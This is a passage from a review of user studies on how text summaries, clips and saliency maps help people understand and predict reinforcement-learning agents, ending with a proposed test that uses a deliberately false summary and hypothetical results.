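| Terra and colleagues | Three control tasks, antenna tilt | Two levels per measurement instead of five | A program | Share of the agent's actions that the text reproduces | 80.2%, against 74.7% |
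| McCalmon and colleagues (CAPS) | Mountain car | Two older graphs; no graph | 163 people | Matching a picture to the graph and giving the next action | 70% got both right, against 16% with the better older graph |
| Liu and colleagues | Mountain car, grid game | None | 44 and 51 students | Confidence before and after | Rose for 48% and 29% |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022 | Robot teams | Animation; adapted 2017 method | 116 people | Questions about the team | 1.8 against 0.9 out of 2; 5.2 against 2.3 out of 6 |
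| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | Robot teams | Adapted single-agent method | 88 people | Whether a new plan would work | 3.1 against 0.6 out of 4 |
| Boggess and colleagues (decentralized teams) | Robot teams without a shared view | Side-by-side graphs | 20 people | Questions about the team | 4.25 against 3.1 out of 6 |
| Ehsan and colleagues, 2019 | Frogger | Random remarks; best human remarks | 128 people | Ratings | Above random, below the best human remarks |
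| Das and colleagues | Connect 4, lunar lander | No explanation, among others | 75 and 105 people | Improvement in people's own play | Greater than with no explanation; in lunar lander, only for shortened text |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics problems | Two other training methods | 45 people | Which answer the explanation leads to | 89.2%, against 63.5% for the better rival |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Search and rescue | Template; text from sample moves; no explanation | 29 people | Preference; next action | Liked about as much as text from sample moves, but better predictions |
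| Admoni and colleagues (SySLLM) | MiniGrid Unlock | Selected video clips | 192 people | Preference; recognition | 75.5% preferred the text; no significant difference in recognition |
| Gyevnar and colleagues (CEMA) | Driving | Best human explanations | 200 people | Ratings | Slightly higher when unlabelled; no significant difference when labelled |
| Gyevnár and colleagues (AXIS) | Driving | Same models without reruns | A language model | Correctness; goal; next manoeuvre | Correctness rose for all five models; predictions were mixed |
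| Kim and colleagues (TalkToAgent) | Water tanks | Prompt without examples | The researchers | Choice of the right tool | 97.5%, against 96.6% |
| Gao and colleagues (Act·ONOMY) | Logs of language-model agents | None | Two people | Agreement on labels | Kappa of 0.81 for broad labels, 0.27 for narrow ones |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (ATLAS) | Security tests | No help | Two language models | Their own success at the task | From 3 and 1 to 17 and 23 successes out of 60 |

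The results can't be ranked against one another, because each study asked different questions and used a different baseline. The widest gaps between a method and its baseline tend to appear when the baseline is weak, such as an older method adapted to a task it was not built for. The gaps were small or absent with stronger baselines, such as well-chosen clips or the best human explanations.

None of these studies asked people to find a fault in an agent, although Hayes and Shah presented fault diagnosis as one of the main uses of their system. The studies also didn't measure how well people worked alongside the agent they had read about. Das and colleagues came closest, but their participants were learning to play the game themselves.

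Terra and colleagues note that human evaluation is prone to bias, which is one argument for using a program to evaluate the text instead. A program can check whether the text matches the log, but not what a person would understand from it.

### When people like an explanation that does not help

The Ms. Pac-Man study allows a direct comparison of opinions and scores, because every participant used all four types of explanation and rated each from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

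| Explanation | Goal identified | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from the sentence as from the clip, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. The text and chart came second for accuracy and last for both ratings, probably because they required some knowledge of how rewards work.

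People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy after they watched a clip, but misleading after they read the sentence. Very confident answers were right 60.3% of the time after the clip and 20.8% of the time after the sentence, though the second figure covers just 48 answers. Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings can't establish whether an explanation works.

The clip showed what the agent might do over many steps and the sentence covered only one, so the difference may come from the content rather than from video being better than text. But the study does show that a clear sentence can make people feel informed about a goal even when the sentence is barely relevant to it.

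For a master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson gave 232 people a video summary of Ms. Pac-Man agents, an explanation built from data about the agents' play, or both. Participants answered questions about the agents' next moves, the parts of the maze that mattered to them, the risks they faced and their overall ability. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but people's reported trust did not directly correlate with their performance. Pierson recommends measuring trust and performance separately.

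Ratings sometimes follow the same pattern as test scores. Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: the ordinary game score, power pills only, and the game score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two saw randomly chosen clips. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, which highlighted in green the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's move.

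For each agent, participants described its strategy and chose up to three objects they thought were most important to it. For the power-pill agent, they gained a point for choosing power pills or Pac-Man and lost a point for choosing any other object.

| Clips | Score for choosing objects | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 3.63 |
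| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Better clips significantly improved both the scores and the satisfaction ratings. Adding saliency maps to random clips halved the score but barely changed satisfaction. The published tests seem to be one-sided tests for improvement, so the p-value of 0.965 for this comparison suggests that a test for harm would have given about 0.035. This was one of several comparisons, so the drop may be due to chance.

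The participants also chose which agent in each of three pairs should play on their behalf. Without saliency maps, those who had seen HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips got an average of 2.1 pairs right. Those who had seen random clips got 1.63, hardly better than the 1.5 expected from guessing. This difference was significant, but the difference in satisfaction with the clips for this task was not.

Some people also misread the saliency maps. In pilot studies, several thought an agent was good because its attention was spread across the screen, when it had not yet learned what to attend to. A written summary could prevent this mistake by explaining what the pattern means, but only if its author had read the pattern correctly.

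### Describing an agent is not the same as predicting it

Someone who can explain an agent's general approach may still be unable to predict its next move. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both abilities with 124 people who had no training in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four areas of a map. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw saliency maps, bars for the different kinds of reward the agent expected, or both.

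Afterwards, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against four basic ideas. People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars seem to have been especially informative, as 36 of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score had seen them.

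At three of the 14 decisions, however, the group with both explanations did worst of the four at predicting the agent's action, and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while participants with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and went wrong. The group with both explanations also took longer and accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) report in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller account of the work, that the combined explanation demanded disproportionate mental effort.

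Three decisions are too few to show that fuller explanations generally make predictions worse. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the group with no explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. At two decisions where the agent acted counterintuitively, no group did better than guessing. Averaging all 14 decisions would have hidden these differences, and testing a summary only on the easy decisions would have made it seem unnecessary.

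The study also provides rare evidence about whether people can find faults in an agent. The agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned to do so in training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Because the fault was in the agent's estimates and not in its visible behaviour, a summary based only on logs of observations and actions would probably miss it.

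### How readers extend a pattern to new cases

A summary can't cover every situation, so readers have to infer what the agent would do in the rest. Lage and colleagues tested this by showing 147 people examples of an agent's behaviour and asking what it would do in nine other situations. The researchers selected the examples to suit either readers who look for the most similar case or readers who work out the agent's goal.

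In a simulator of HIV treatment, 78% of participants said they made their predictions by looking for similar cases. Those whose examples suited this approach got 45% of the predictions right, compared with 33% for the others and 25% for guessing. In a grid world of coloured tiles, the choice of examples made almost no difference. Participants got 38% right with one set and 37% with the other, compared with 20% for guessing. Their approach seemed to matter more there. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, and the 11 who described copying similar cases were right 27% of the time. But people chose their own approach, so those who inferred a goal may have been better at the task anyway.

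People missed much of the information in the examples. A program that inferred the agent's goal from grid-world examples chosen to reveal it got all nine test situations right, but people given the same examples averaged 37%. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions stated that it responded only to tile colour.

These participants saw examples rather than text. A sentence such as "the agent heads for blue tiles" would tell readers the goal directly and might raise their scores considerably. If the sentence named the wrong colour, nearly all of them would probably make the same mistake.

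In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a method from mathematics teaching to try to help people learn more from examples. Participants learned how two simulated robots chose their routes, one delivering a package and the other sometimes riding a skateboard. During training, one group predicted the robot's route, and another did the same and explained its reasoning. The third group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and then gave the right one. The wrong routes were based on mistakes people had often made in an earlier study.

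Thirty-nine people took a test straight after the training, and 30 of them took a second test one to two days later. The type of training made no significant difference to the results of either test. The groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse, which the thesis presents as a sign of better retention. But these differences were not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for the reward lost through wrong ones). The group that explained its own reasoning reduced its lost reward the most, but only eight of its 13 members took the second test, and those eight may have been more motivated than the rest.

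In the pilot study, participants often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If readers of summaries do the same, they will rate a summary that matches their expectations above one that corrects them. Other studies that rely on such ratings could then favour plausible errors over surprising facts.

### A test that could expose a false summary

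The two agents from the key-and-door room would suit a better test. One fetches the key only when the door is closed, while the other always fetches it. Researchers could recruit people who had never seen either agent and ask them about the one that always fetches the key, after giving each person one of three things:

- No summary
- A true summary: "The agent fetches the key before going to the reward, even if the door is already open."
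- A false but fluent summary: "The agent fetches the key when it needs to open the door."

Everyone would then predict what the agent does in several situations, and those with a summary would rate it. Here is one possible set of results, with invented numbers:

| Group | Correct predictions when the door is open | Rating of the summary, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 20% | – |
| True summary | 85% | 4.1 |
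| False summary | 10% | 4.2 |

These results would show that the true summary helps, that the false one misleads, and that ratings cannot be used to distinguish the two. If both groups with a summary scored about 20%, people would seem to be ignoring the summaries. If the group without a summary scored 85%, people would not need one.

The test depends on agents with known differences, because otherwise the researchers couldn't be sure which summary was false. Zhang et al. knew the differences because they wrote the agents' rules themselves. Huber et al. and Towers et al. created differences by changing the rewards, though a reward does not guarantee a particular habit. Admoni et al. gave two Unlock agents different fields of view, but did not establish in advance how the agents' habits would differ. Huber et al. also wrote down the right answers before the study began, which kept them from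 adjusting the answers to fit the results.

A group that gets no explanation shows what people would have guessed without one. Separate studies by McCalmon, Das, Zhang and Anderson, each with colleagues, included such a group, but the user studies by Admoni and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues did not. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one in every study and suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve instead. By that standard, the sentence in the Ms. Pac-Man study was closer to a baseline than to an explanation.

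None of the studies included a deliberately false summary of an agent. Ehsan and colleagues used random remarks from other moments of Frogger, and people rated these remarks lower, but a remark about the wrong moment is easy to spot when people can see the video. Many of the explanations that Zhang and colleagues based on sample moves contained errors, but the errors were accidental, so the researchers could not control how plausible they were. Narayan's participants knew that the routes they had to correct were wrong.

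The questions should also go beyond the text. If the true summary says what the agent does when the door is open, asking about that mostly tests whether people read it. A harder question is what the agent does if the door opens while it is already on its way to the key, or if the key is in the corner furthest from the door. Researchers can find the right answer by running the agent. Lage and colleagues asked only about situations missing from the examples, and in 2023 Boggess and colleagues asked about a new plan. In the studies of policy graphs by McCalmon, Liu and their colleagues, people had the graph in front of them and could look up the answers.

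Finally, the groups have to be large enough. If 50% of people answer a question correctly without a summary and 70% with one, a study needs about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person more questions would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Narayan's groups had 12 to 14 people at the start, and Narayan estimates in the thesis that each would have needed at least 20, and perhaps 40.
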